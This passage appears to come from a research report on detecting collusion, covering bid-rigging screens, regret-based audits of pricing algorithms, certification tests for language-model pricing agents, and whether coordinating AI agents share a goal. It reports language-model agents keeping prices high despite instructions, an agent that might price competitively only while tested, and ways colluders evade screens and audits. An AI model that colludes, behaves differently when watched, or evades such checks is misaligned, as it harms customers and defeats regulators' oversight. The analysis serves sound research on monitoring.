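The perch prices illustrate another kind of behavioral screen, which tests for structural breaks, or abrupt changes in how prices depend on things like cost and demand. The analyst models this relationship and checks whether it changes abruptly at some date. Prices dropped and began to follow costs more closely after the perch conspiracy collapsed. They should rise and follow costs less closely when a cartel forms. According to Idowu and colleagues, regulators of wholesale electricity markets routinely use screens of this type.

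Competition can also produce breaks in pricing, but these should have an identifiable cause. The consulting firm Oxera (2018) mentions changes in technology and firms leaving the market as innocent reasons why a market may look collusive. New pricing software is a change in technology. The breaks that Assad and colleagues found in German gas stations' pricing, for example, suggested when stations had adopted software, but not that they were colluding. Investigators can learn from a break when something happened, which is useful if they then have to search a company's records.

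### Rigged bids

Screens have been most successful in procurement auctions, where firms bid for a contract and the lowest bid wins. A bidding cartel typically chooses the winner in advance, and the other members submit "cover bids", which are meant to lose but make the auction look competitive. An authority can see every bid in every auction, which gives it far more data than the final price alone.

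Imhof (2017) applied several simple measures to a known cartel in Switzerland. Bids in rigged auctions were closer together overall, which lowered their coefficient of variation. But the gap between the lowest and second-lowest bids grew, while the gaps between the losing bids shrank. Dividing the first gap by the standard deviation of the losing bids captures both changes. With bids of 100, 102, 106 and 111, the result is 2/4.5, or about 0.4. With bids of 100, 105, 106 and 107, it is 5/1, or 5. Competing firms that each estimate their own costs have no reason to produce one low bid and a tight cluster of higher ones.

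Screening of this kind can work in practice. In Switzerland, a combination of screens isolated a group of firms that seemed to be taking turns at winning. This led the Swiss competition commission to open an investigation, and in 2016 it sanctioned the firms for bid rigging.

The economists Sylvain Chassang, Kei Kawai, Jun Nakabayashi and Juan Ortner found a related pattern in Japanese procurement auctions. They calculated the difference between each bid and the lowest competing bid. Competition should produce many narrow wins and narrow losses. The Japanese data contained surprisingly few of either, and winning bids tended to have no other bids close to them.

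This is suspicious because the winners were leaving money on the table. Suppose a firm bids 100 in a series of auctions and wins a quarter of them. Hardly any rival bids lie just above its own, so if it had bid 101, it would still have won 24.9 percent. With a cost of c per contract, its average profit per auction would have changed

from 0.25 × (100 − c) = 25 − 0.25c

to 0.249 × (101 − c) = 25.149 − 0.249c

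The second amount is larger whatever c is. An investigator therefore doesn't need to know the firm's costs to conclude that it wasn't maximizing its own profit. A cartel member might still bid this way, because its bid is part of a plan for the whole group.

Chassang and his coauthors developed this idea into what they call robust screens. Such a screen flags firms only if their bids would be inconsistent with competition whatever their costs were and whatever they could have known about each other. It is designed so that, with enough auctions, it should almost never flag competitive firms. However, a cartel can also pass if some competitive explanation fits its bids. How often that happens is unknown, because there is no complete list of cartels to check the results against.

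Kawai and Nakabayashi used a different feature of Japanese auctions. The government sets a secret maximum price, and if every bid is above it, the same firms bid again shortly afterward. If the two lowest bids in the first round are almost equal and the firms are competing, luck largely determines which firm came first, so the two should often change places in the second round. In the data, the first-round leader almost always had the lowest bid again, however small its lead, but the firms in second and third place often changed places. The natural explanation is that the firms had already decided who would win.

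The study used a statistical test to identify about 1,000 construction firms whose conduct was inconsistent with competition. These firms had won about 7,600 projects worth some $8.6 billion, close to a fifth of the projects in the data. For most of the firms, there was no conviction that could confirm the test result.

### What the error rates mean

To measure how often a screen is wrong, researchers need auctions already known to be rigged or competitive. Martin Huber and David Imhof had such data for the Swiss construction industry. They calculated measures like the coefficient of variation of the bids in each auction and trained machine learning models to combine them. The models classified more than 80 percent of new auctions correctly. The error rates differed between rigged and competitive auctions, and an authority can wrongly flag fewer competitive auctions only by missing more rigged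 ones.

In a later study with Rieko Ishii, Huber and Imhof correctly classified 88 to 97 percent of auctions when they trained and tested their models on a cartel in Okinawa, Japan. Accuracy dropped substantially when they trained a model on Japanese auctions and tested it on Swiss ones, or the reverse, because some measures for competitive Japanese auctions looked like those for rigged Swiss ones. The models did well again when the training data came from both countries. These results are less encouraging than Idowu and colleagues suggest when they cite this line of work as evidence that a model trained in one country can work well in others.

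Even an accurate screen produces many false alarms if collusion is uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 auctions are rigged, and a screen correctly classifies 80 percent of both the rigged and the competitive auctions. It flags 40 rigged auctions and 190 competitive ones, so only about 17 percent of the flagged auctions are rigged. At 95 percent accuracy, the share is still only one half. An authority can improve on this by looking for firms that are flagged repeatedly, since false alarms should be spread more evenly across firms. However, a firm with unusual but innocent bidding habits would also be flagged repeatedly.

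Researchers can also label an auction as rigged in the training data only if someone caught the cartel. A model trained on those cases may be good at finding the kind of cartel that gets caught anyway. There is no comparable set of confirmed cases of collusion between separate learning algorithms, so the published error rates do not show how well the models would detect it.

### How colluders can adapt

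Firms that know what an authority is looking for can avoid it. In slides presenting the variance screen, Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and Taylor therefore say that a good screen should be costly to avoid even if everyone knows about it. Their own screen meets this condition if changing prices is costly for a cartel, because members that want to look competitive have to keep agreeing on new prices, and each round of talks is another chance to fall out or get caught. Software weakens this protection because a program can change prices every few minutes at almost no cost, so it could easily add some random movement to a high price.

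Bidders can also adapt. A variance screen flags auctions in which the bids are unusually close together, so a cartel may tell the designated losers to bid well above the winner. But this isolates the winning bid, and the pattern that Chassang and his coauthors noticed in Japan may have arisen this way. Using several screens together makes adaptation harder, because a change that helps a cartel pass one screen can make it fail another.

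A badly designed screen can even help a cartel. If a member risks setting off an investigation by undercutting the cartel's price, the authority is in effect punishing it for competing, which makes the cartel more stable. A screen that competitive firms almost never fail avoids this problem, because a firm that leaves the cartel and starts to compete is unlikely to trigger an investigation.

### From a flag to a case

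Screens also have a more basic legal problem than false alarms. Tacit collusion is not illegal in itself, but Oxera notes that it can leave the same patterns in the data as explicit collusion. Steady prices, or prices that stop following costs, could come from an agreement or from firms that have merely learned what to expect from each other. In a US court, a screen can help establish parallel conduct or show that firms acted against their own interests, but in a market with few sellers, judges will usually want more evidence.

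An authority therefore treats a flag as a reason to investigate. It can ask the firms for an explanation, search their offices and messages, or offer one of them leniency. With a conventional cartel, these steps often uncover the agreement that the statistics could not show. If the firms' algorithms learned to coordinate by themselves, there may be no messages to find, and the best remaining evidence is the software, which investigators can run under conditions they choose.

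## Testing an algorithm instead of a market

Courts look for an agreement partly because they can't observe a manager's pricing strategy. Harrington points out that when software sets prices, investigators can read the program or run it and watch how it responds. A law could then prohibit collusion itself instead of the communication that usually leads to it.

### Banning a class of pricing rules

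Harrington proposes making certain types of pricing algorithm illegal, whatever the firm intended. In a market with only two possible prices, for example, the law could ban any rule that bases a firm's price on its rival's last price, because a firm can't reward or punish a rival without such a rule. He doesn't recommend this ban for real markets, where firms have good reasons to watch their competitors, such as estimating their own demand. A workable ban would have to target only the rules that use a firm's price to influence what its rivals charge next.

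He suggests finding these rules by experiment. Researchers would run many learning algorithms in simulated markets and look for properties that appear when prices end up high but not when they end up competitive. They would then rerun the simulations with those properties forbidden, to check that high prices become rarer and competitive prices stay the same. A property is a good candidate for a ban if this ratio is high:

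P(banned | collusive) / P(banned | competitive)

If a ban covered 80 percent of collusive algorithms and 10 percent of competitive ones, the ratio of the two shares would be 8. If collusion and efficient pricing depended on the same properties, the ratio would be close to 1, and the ban would do as much harm as good. Harrington expects the properties to be fairly distinct, since a firm can estimate demand or adjust quickly to market conditions without trying to influence its rivals. However, a ban on reward-punishment rules would not cover either of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' sellers.

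To enforce a ban, investigators could inspect the code or test the program with simulated data. Inspection might work for a Q-learning table, but it reveals little about a neural network, so investigators would have to feed the program different past prices, costs and demand conditions and record its responses, much as Calvano and colleagues did with their forced price cuts.

Harrington concedes that investigators can test only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and that an algorithm that keeps learning may have changed since it set the suspicious prices. He thinks it may be enough to vary the rivals' prices under a representative sample of other conditions. He suggests that the legal basis could be the FTC's power to act against "unfair methods of competition", which doesn't depend on proof of an agreement.

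### Regret as a measure of competition

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that uses a log of what the algorithm did while the seller was using it, and needs neither the code nor a simulated market. They treat a seller as competing if its prices were close to the most profitable ones, given what its rivals were charging. A seller can meet this standard whatever its rivals do.

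The audit measures the distance from this standard by calibrated regret, the average extra profit per round the seller could have made by consistently replacing some of its prices with others:

R = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [ (σ(pₜ) − c) xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) xₜ(pₜ) ]

Here T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the seller's price in round t, c is its unit cost, and xₜ(p) is the quantity it would have sold in that round at price p. The rule σ assigns a replacement to each price. For example, it might replace every price of 5 with 4.

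The calculation holds rivals' prices fixed, so a seller can't justify a high price by fear of retaliation. If all four firms in Lee's market charge the joint-monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.201 but could have earned 0.355 by charging 1.60. Each firm's regret is therefore about 0.15 per period. At the competitive price of 1.33, regret is zero. Regret is also positive for sellers whose prices are high because their software failed to find a profitable price cut.

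If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks toward zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, where each seller's price is the most profitable one given what that price reveals about market conditions and the other sellers.

Hartline and colleagues show why external regret, the shortfall from the best single price, is too lenient a measure. In their example, two sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 under competition, but they collude and charge 0.66. The first seller can recognize customers who would pay no more than 0.50 to either seller, and it charges them 0.30. Under the example's demand assumptions, it earns about 0.178 per customer, slightly more than the 0.177 it could earn with any single price, so it has no external regret. But it would have earned about 0.191 by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so it does have calibrated regret.

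The problem can arise without private information. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* proves that one seller can manipulate a common type of learning algorithm so that both sellers charge more than the competitive price while neither has external regret. These sellers would pass the audit of external regret that *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) mentions as an option for regulators.

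Calibrated regret is designed to allow sellers' prices to move together. Hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher during the week, so they can all charge more on a Tuesday without colluding. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove that in some games, a broad class of algorithms that make full use of what they learn can't avoid generating valuable information for one another. They conclude that laws against all exchange of information between algorithms would also rule out competitive learning, and they count California's new law among the attempts to suppress such exchange.

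The proof depends on specially constructed games, though, and the paper cites other work in which common algorithms reach the competitive price in some pricing games. California's law also requires a conspiracy or coercion, so the argument applies better to a blanket ban than to that law.

### Estimating regret from a log

An auditor can see how much a seller sold at the price it charged, but not how much it would have sold at other prices. The algorithm therefore sometimes has to charge other prices at random. In each round, it records the probability it gave to each price, the price it charged and the quantity it sold. To estimate demand, the auditor divides the quantity sold in each round by the probability of the price charged, so that sales at rarely used prices count for more.

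Suppose a seller can charge 4 or 5, and one potential customer arrives in each round. The algorithm charges 5 with a probability of 0.9 and 4 with a probability of 0.1. After 1,000 rounds, its log contains the following:

| Price | Rounds | Sales | Estimated chance of a sale | Profit per round if the unit cost is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 900 | 360 | (360/0.9)/1,000 = 0.40 | 3 × 0.40 = 1.20 |
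| 4 | 100 | 70 | (70/0.1)/1,000 = 0.70 | 2 × 0.70 = 1.40 |

*Invented example; own calculation.*

Charging 4 instead of 5 would have earned 0.20 more per round in nine tenths of the rounds, so the seller's estimated regret is 0.18. Replacing 4 with 5 would have lost money and adds nothing. (External regret is also 0.18 here. The two measures can disagree about whether a seller has any regret only if there are at least three prices.)

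The auditor usually doesn't know the seller's cost. Hartline and colleagues therefore calculate plausible regret, which is the seller's lowest regret across the range of costs the regulator considers reasonable. At a cost of c, charging 4 instead of 5 would have gained 0.8 − 0.3c per round. If the regulator thinks the cost is between 1 and 2.2, plausible regret is 0.9 × 0.14, or about 0.13. But if the range extends to 3, it includes a cost of 2.67, at which both prices are equally profitable. Plausible regret is then zero, although the seller's true cost is 2.

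The regulator also chooses a regret threshold r and an acceptable error rate α. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most r passes with a probability of at least 1 − α. A seller whose plausible regret is 2r or more fails with at least the same probability. Sellers in between have no guaranteed result. A seller passes only if its estimated regret plus a margin of error is at most 2r, so it can fail because its log contains too little information.

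The number of rounds that guarantees this accuracy is

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (k·p̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of possible prices, p̄ the highest of them, and π the lowest probability the algorithm gives to any price. In the two-price example, with r = 0.05 and α = 0.05, this comes to about 49 million rounds. A seller that changed its price once a minute would need 93 years. After only 1,000 rounds, the margin of error would be about 11, more than twice the highest price, so nobody could pass.

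The formula is a worst-case bound, and better methods may need far less data. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* acknowledges the problem and describes the audit as better suited to online markets with very frequent transactions.

### Untried prices and uncertain costs

The original audit requires sellers to have some chance of charging every possible price in every round. Many competitive sellers would fail it for harmless reasons, such as always charging 2.99 and never 3.00. The refined version replaces the missing data with the least favorable assumption that fits the log. Since demand doesn't rise with price, sales at an untried price can't exceed sales at a lower price the seller tried. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought. The result is pessimistic regret, the highest regret consistent with the data.

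Suppose the seller in the example had always charged 5. The auditor would have to assume that all customers might have bought at 4, for a profit of 2.00 per round instead of 1.20. Pessimistic regret would be 0.80, and the seller would fail. A seller that never tries a lower price can't easily show that a price cut would have been unprofitable. The refined audit still passes at least as many sellers as any other test that reliably detects regret that doesn't shrink over time.

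The same paper tests what happens when the regulator knows little about costs. Two Q-learning algorithms without memory competed for a million rounds, with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 correctly entered in their software. In most of the 100 runs, they settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive outcome. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost and about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the test if the regulator knew its cost but pass if the regulator thought 0.30 was possible.

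Neither seller had lied. The algorithms had reached prices that would have been competitive for less efficient firms. The paper recommends investigating what costs are reasonable in each market, which requires some of the work the audit was meant to avoid. When an outside company supplies the software, the regulator could instead require that company to record the costs that sellers enter.

### Certifying agents before they set prices

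Auditing a log can find a problem only after customers have paid the high prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer et al., 2026) argues that agents that reason before answering should have to pass a behavioral test before making market decisions. In the main experiments, two copies of a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 set prices in the two-firm logit market. Each condition had 20 runs of 300 periods, with prices starting near the competitive level. Riemer and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4.

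| Model and instructions | Average price | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, maximize profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek, maximize profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek, the same with a definition of a cartel | 2.07 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4, maximize profit | 1.55 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4, maximize profit and avoid collusion | 1.47 | 0.00 |
| Joint monopoly | 1.93 | 1 |

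*Results from Riemer and colleagues.*

When told to avoid collusion, the DeepSeek agents raised their prices almost to the monopoly level. Riemer and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents tend to collude even when instructed not to. But the firms' profits fell, and the 95 percent confidence interval for Δ runs from about −0.10 to 0.47, so they may have earned no more than under competition. The paper describes these agents as less rational. Customers were clearly worse off, but it is doubtful that the agents were coordinating.

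GPT-5.4 followed the instruction and charged the competitive price. So a ban in the prompt can work, but a regulator can't rely on it without testing the particular model. Fines had little effect on the DeepSeek agents. Δ was 0.39 when another agent could fine both firms for anticompetitive pricing, compared with 0.44 otherwise.

A firm's instructions are therefore a poor guide to how its agent will price, and an agent's written reasoning is not reliable evidence of its intent either. Riemer and colleagues would judge agents only by their prices and profits. They set out four principles:

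- The tests must stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers can't train a model to pass them.
- An agent must price close to the competitive level, because low profits alone could also result from charging too much.
- It must face a variety of opponents, including copies of itself and programs known to collude or compete.
- The certificate covers one fixed prompt template, and further training or extra instructions void it.

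The DeepSeek results show why the second principle matters. A certifier who looked only at Δ would think the instruction to avoid collusion had helped. Lee's experiments support the third principle, since the same model could charge very different prices depending on its rivals. The paper doesn't design a certification test.

### What the tests cost and what they can miss

The main drawback of the original audit is the random pricing. Hartline and colleagues show that a seller can adapt almost any good algorithm by having it pick a price at random in a share kπ of rounds, where k is the number of prices and π is the minimum probability of each. With 15 prices and a minimum probability of 1 percent, 15 percent of prices would be random. Halving this share would roughly quadruple the data required. A large online retailer might be able to collect that much data, but a small shop with a few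 dozen sales a day could not. The refined audit doesn't make sellers use prices they would rather avoid. Chassang and Ortner have proposed an alternative in which each seller attaches a monitoring program to its algorithm to keep regret low.

Certification needs no data from real sales, but it may require many tests. A certificate for one product, prompt and region gives little information about others, while a certificate for a model in general could miss problems that arise only in certain markets. Riemer and colleagues leave open which kind to use.

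Simulated tests may also fail to resemble the market. Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits in the laboratory but not on the road, and an agent that recognizes a test could likewise price competitively until the test ends. An audit of real sales largely avoids this problem, but its result depends on the length of a round. Suppose each round in the log lasts a week, and rivals match any price cut within minutes. The week's sales already reflect their response, so the price cut looks unprofitable and a colluding seller can pass. The regulator would have to require rounds shorter than the rivals' reaction time.

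An agent can also change after it receives a certificate. Voiding the certificate after further training deals with the obvious cases. But Fish and colleagues changed GPT-4's prices just by replacing the plans in its notes, and an agent in a real market rewrites its notes constantly. Harrington suggests that firms could program their software to test itself periodically. The audit handles change better because it assesses what the seller did during a given period, whichever program was running. A seller that flips a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one passes the audit if the competitive one comes up. A certificate could therefore screen out agents that are bad from the start, but only continued auditing would catch agents that turn bad later.

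### A stricter standard than people face

Managers may lawfully keep prices high because they expect rivals to match any cut, but a seller whose software did the same would fail the audit. In a 1988 ruling that Hartline and colleagues quote, Judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". Such an order would be almost impossible to follow or enforce when a person sets the prices, but it is feasible for software because firms can install existing algorithms with low calibrated regret.

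Riemer and colleagues argue that the law tolerates tacit collusion among people because it is difficult, unstable and hard to prove, and that these reasons no longer hold for AI agents. Their argument is stronger on proof than on difficulty or instability. The Australian gasoline retailers coordinated without software, so people can do it too, at least in some markets. But investigators can rerun software and log the probability of every price it considered, which they can't do with a manager.

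The audit is also stricter in that a seller can fail it without colluding, merely because its software optimizes poorly, even though firms are free to price badly. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* replies that a profit-seeking firm has no good reason to use such software when better programs are readily available. That is reasonable for a large retailer, but less so for a small seller using a few simple rules. If the standard applied only to software, a firm could try to escape it by having an employee approve each recommended price. The law would therefore also have to define when a person is really making the decision.

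## Whether coordinated agents share a goal

An auditor can fail two sellers for charging too much without deciding what either was trying to do. That question is harder to avoid when overseeing other AI systems, because the remedy depends on whether the systems share a goal. If several systems act alike only because of how each one learned, retraining or replacing one of them may be enough to stop the coordination. If together they pursue an objective that nobody gave them, they may find another way to the same result.

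### Three explanations for the same price

Suppose two sellers charge 1.80 in a market where the competitive price is 1.47. Each may be pursuing only its own profit, and may keep its price high because the other would respond to a cut. The sellers then have separate goals, and the high price is an equilibrium between them. This was the case in about half of Calvano and colleagues' main sessions.

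The price may also be a by-product of learning, as in the spontaneous coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza describe. To an outside observer, this can look like agreement. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* makes the same point about organizations that run many similar AI agents. If a shared weakness leads them all to the same wrong conclusion, a human operator may think the agents checked the work and agreed.

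The two sellers may instead behave like one company with two products, as if their only objective were combined profit. This description could fit even if neither program contained that objective. It is hard to say what would make it more than a metaphor.

### When a group counts as an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test based only on behavior. An observer takes the "intentional stance" toward something by assuming it is a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. If this makes its behavior "usefully and voluminously predictable", Dennett counts it as an intentional system. People pass this test, but a volcano fails because observers can predict it better using physics.

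Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that some organized groups are agents over and above their members. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defends this view by arguing that social scientists can't explain what companies and states do without treating them as agents. Economists, for example, treat a firm as an agent whenever they write that it maximizes profit. List argues that if an explanation can't do without some property, that is a provisional reason to believe the property is real.

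List does not extend the argument to every group that coordinates. Workers on strike and villagers who maintain a common well act together, gain from it and may share intentions, but they remain separate agents. By this standard, even an explicit cartel is not necessarily a group agent. The language-model sellers that agreed to take turns at the best trades had a common plan, but the only goal in each seller's instructions was its own profit.

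List treats predictability only as evidence of agency. He says an agent must also have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. Two Q-learning algorithms together fit this definition poorly, because each table holds estimates of one firm's profit and neither represents combined profit. This doesn't rule out a shared goal, since List and Pettit have shown that a group can hold attitudes that none of its members hold. Other philosophers question whether group agents exist. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's view with an account, based on Michael Tomasello's research on human evolution, in which individuals synchronize their intentions.

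*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently, which investigators can test by experiment. A firm, for example, will change its prices if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly isn't an agent, because it won't adjust if someone widens the pipe.

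A Q-learning pricing algorithm that has stopped learning follows a fixed table, and would keep following it if demand changed. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the learning process would therefore be an agent, but the finished table generally would not. A forced price cut shows how finished tables react to each other, but to find out what the pair is pursuing, researchers would have to change the market and let both algorithms learn again.

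Whether a system contains one agent or two can also depend on how detailed the observer's model is. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a common design for learning systems in which a component called the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and a component called the actor picks the action the critic rates highest. A detailed model of this system has two agents with different objectives, while a coarser model has one agent that pursues reward. Their method also merges agents that have the same objective. For example, it assigns all the decisions of a person and a robot with a shared objective to a single agent.

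### Measuring a goal by how well it predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. In simple cases, the measure is

G = max over β of E[ Σ ( log P_β(d) − log(1/k) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, d is the option it chose, and k is the number of options it had. P_β(d) is the probability that a model agent with the goal in question would have chosen d, given what the system could observe. The model agent picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more reliably. Because the formula takes the maximum over β, a system that pursues a goal unreliably can still count as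 having it.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right and finds the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting model assigns probability 0.8 to going toward the cheese, so its average log probability is −0.50. Guessing gives log(1/2), or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for one decision between two options. A system that acts at random scores zero, and so does any system whose decisions can't affect the goal.

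Nothing in the formula requires all the decisions to come from the same individual, so it can be extended to a group. Let G(joint) be the score for predicting every member's decisions from one combined objective, and G(separate) the score for predicting each member's decisions from its own. Joint goal-directedness is then

J = G(joint) − G(separate)

Banchio and Mantegazza's game shows how this works. With g = 1.8, a player who cooperates adds 1.60 to the two players' combined payoff and gives up 0.20 of its own, whatever the other player does. Suppose both cooperate 95 percent of the time. A model that pursues the combined payoff can match this exactly and scores 0.49 per player, or 0.99 in total, out of a possible 1.39. A model in which each player pursues its own payoff in the current round expects defection and can't beat guessing, so it scores 0. J is 0.99. (The extension has to rule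 out negative values of β. MacDermott and colleagues' original measure gives full marks to a system that reliably does the opposite of what its goal requires, and the separate goals would then fit equally well.)

But the result changes if each player remembers earlier rounds and would respond to a single defection by defecting forever. If a player values the next round at 0.9 times the current one, continued cooperation is worth 36 to it and defecting is worth 21.8. A model of two selfish but patient players then predicts cooperation as well as the combined objective does, and J falls to 0. The players make the same choices in both cases, so J depends on whether the observer's model of selfish players includes future payoffs.

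J can also be misleadingly high. Memoryless learners that cooperate through spontaneous coupling can't deter each other with a strategy, so selfish models predict their behavior badly and J is high. But their cooperation is an accidental result of how they update their estimates.

Economists already make a similar comparison with market data. Calder-Wang and Kim found that some landlords' rents fit a model of combined profit better than a model of separate profits. Their model of separate profits left out fear of retaliation, so patient landlords who each cared only about their own profit could also have produced that result. A shared vendor is also the one case in which a joint objective could literally exist, since a programmer could write it into the code.

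MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends heavily on which variables the observer includes and describes behavior only under the conditions observed. They suggest that changing those conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish true goals from goals that merely happen to fit the observed behavior.

### Changing the market to find the goal

The three explanations predict different responses when researchers interfere with a market.

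| Change | Separate goals in equilibrium | By-product of learning | One shared objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price is forced down for a period | Punishment, then possibly a return | Depends on the algorithm | Immediate return |
| The agents stop valuing the future | Price falls to the competitive level | Little change | No change |
| One firm's costs fall | Each firm still earns more than under competition | No clear prediction | Sales move to the cheaper firm, even if the other loses |
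| A newcomer replaces one agent | Depends on the newcomer's strategy | Often lost until both relearn | The remaining agents try to restore the outcome |

*Own summary of what each explanation implies.*

Separate goals explain recovery from a disturbance as well as a shared goal does, though recovery can look like the best evidence for a shared one. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms returned to high prices from nearly every starting point. A system can return to the same outcome without aiming for it, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl. A reward-punishment strategy also includes a way back to the high price, so algorithms with separate goals could recover by following it.

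After a forced price cut, the agents fought a price war that cost both firms money before prices rose again. This counts against a shared goal, because a single owner of both firms would have reversed the cut right away. Only agents that need to deter each other have a reason to keep prices low for a while.

Experiments on patience support the same conclusion. The joint-monopoly price doesn't depend on how much agents value the future, so a group that pursued combined profit would charge it at any discount factor. But Calvano and colleagues' algorithms and Keppo and colleagues' language-model agents both charged less when they were less patient, so their high prices depended on how much each agent valued its own future profit. Some of Asker and colleagues' learners, however, charged high prices without giving the future any weight, as we would expect if those prices were a by-product of learning.

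Unequal costs make the explanations easier to tell apart, because the outcome that is best for the group can leave one member worse off than competition would. Suppose one firm in Calvano and colleagues' two-firm market has a unit cost of 1 and the other has a unit cost of 0.5.

| | Price, high-cost firm | Price, low-cost firm | Profit, high-cost firm | Profit, low-cost firm | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
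| Competition | 1.37 | 1.20 | 0.122 | 0.454 | 0.576 |
| Joint monopoly | 2.20 | 1.70 | 0.113 | 0.835 | 0.948 |

*Own calculation from Calvano and colleagues' demand formula.*

Maximizing combined profit requires the high-cost firm to price itself almost out of the market and earn less than it would by competing. A single owner of both firms would accept this, but a selfish high-cost firm would refuse unless the other firm paid it, and the algorithms have no way to make payments. In the simulations, the algorithms split the gains in favor of the high-cost firm, which lowered their combined profit. This is the clearest evidence that they did not share an objective, because two parties with separate interests would do the same.

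Adding firms gives a weaker version of the same test. The joint-monopoly price rises slightly with each extra product, from 2.00 with three firms to about 2.10 with five. Keppo and colleagues' agents matched that price with three firms but fell far short of it with five. However, the competitive price also falls as firms enter, and a larger group might be worse at pursuing a shared goal.

A cleaner experiment would change the price that maximizes combined profit without changing each firm's immediate incentives. In Hansen and colleagues' market, the competitive price is 0.40 and the joint-monopoly price is 0.80. If each firm had to pay a fee of 0.06 times its *rival's* price, the competitive price would remain 0.40, because a firm can't change its rival's current price and so its best reply would stay the same. The joint optimum would drop to 0.70, because each firm's price would now cost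 the other money. A group that pursued combined profit should move to 0.70. Sufficiently patient selfish firms could stay at 0.80, but they might also move to 0.70 because both would gain. Researchers would therefore learn more if prices stayed at 0.80 than if they moved to 0.70, which would fit both explanations. None of the pricing experiments described so far included a fee like this.

Companies usually go on pursuing profit when employees leave. The Q-learning algorithms lost most of their coordination when they got new partners, and recovered it only by adapting to each other again. Language-model agents would probably keep coordinating more easily after a replacement, since a firm could swap one copy of a model for another and hardly notice. But that would show only that the copies behave alike. A better test of whether agents share a goal would introduce one that prices differently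 and record whether the others act to bring it into line. In Lee's markets, the Gemini and Claude firms seldom responded when a rival undercut them.

Most of the evidence suggests that Q-learners coordinate while pursuing separate goals, with some help from learning errors. The question is more open for language models because researchers have not yet tested them with unequal costs, the way Calvano and colleagues tested Q-learners.

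### Measuring coordination in groups of language models

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested language-model agents outside markets by having ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. In each round, every agent names a whole number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate or see each other's guesses, and they don't know how many are playing. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond the same way, the total swings from one side of the target to the other, so they do better if they take on different roles.

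Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. One contained only the rules, another also gave each agent a persona with a job and personality, and the last added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. One of Riedl's tests compares how well the group predicts its own future with how well its members do:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

V is the group's error, the distance between the total and the target. Xₖ is how far agent k's guess is from an equal share of the target. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive S means the group's current error contains information about its next error that the members' guesses, taken one at a time, do not contain.

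S was positive on average with all three prompts, but the effect is clear only across many runs. Only about 3.5 percent of individual runs were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, no more than chance would produce, so the evidence for any single group is weak. The prompts differed much more on another measure, how well the current guesses of three agents jointly predict the group's next error. It was close to zero with the plain rules and with personas, and clearly positive when the agents were also told to think about each other. Those groups also developed the most stable differences between their members.

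However, the groups did not win significantly more often with any one prompt. Success was associated with a combination of alignment between agents and complementary contributions, and neither predicted it alone. Three other large models gave broadly similar results. A small Llama model mostly failed to escape the swings, and agents running on the reasoning model Qwen3 sometimes deliberated endlessly about how to reconcile their own search with the group's feedback.

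These agents shared a goal from the start because their instructions told them to hit the target. Riedl's measures show how tightly a group works together, but not whose goal it is working toward. In a market, an analyst could use combined profit as the group signal, but sellers that punish each other's price cuts would also score highly, since each one's price helps predict the others' next prices. Riedl similarly warns against reading much into the scores, because simple reinforcement learners can produce this kind of structure too. The effect of the prompt is probably more useful to an overseer. One instruction to consider the other agents, which a developer might add for good reasons, changed how a group of separate agents behaved as a whole.

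### What this implies for wider AI risk

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list miscoordination, conflict and collusion as three ways groups of AI agents can fail, and list "emergent agency" separately as a risk factor. The pricing experiments support separating collusion from emergent agency, since the Q-learners coordinated without becoming anything like a single agent. The paper's case study of collusion is the German gasoline market, where a shared vendor remains a possible explanation.

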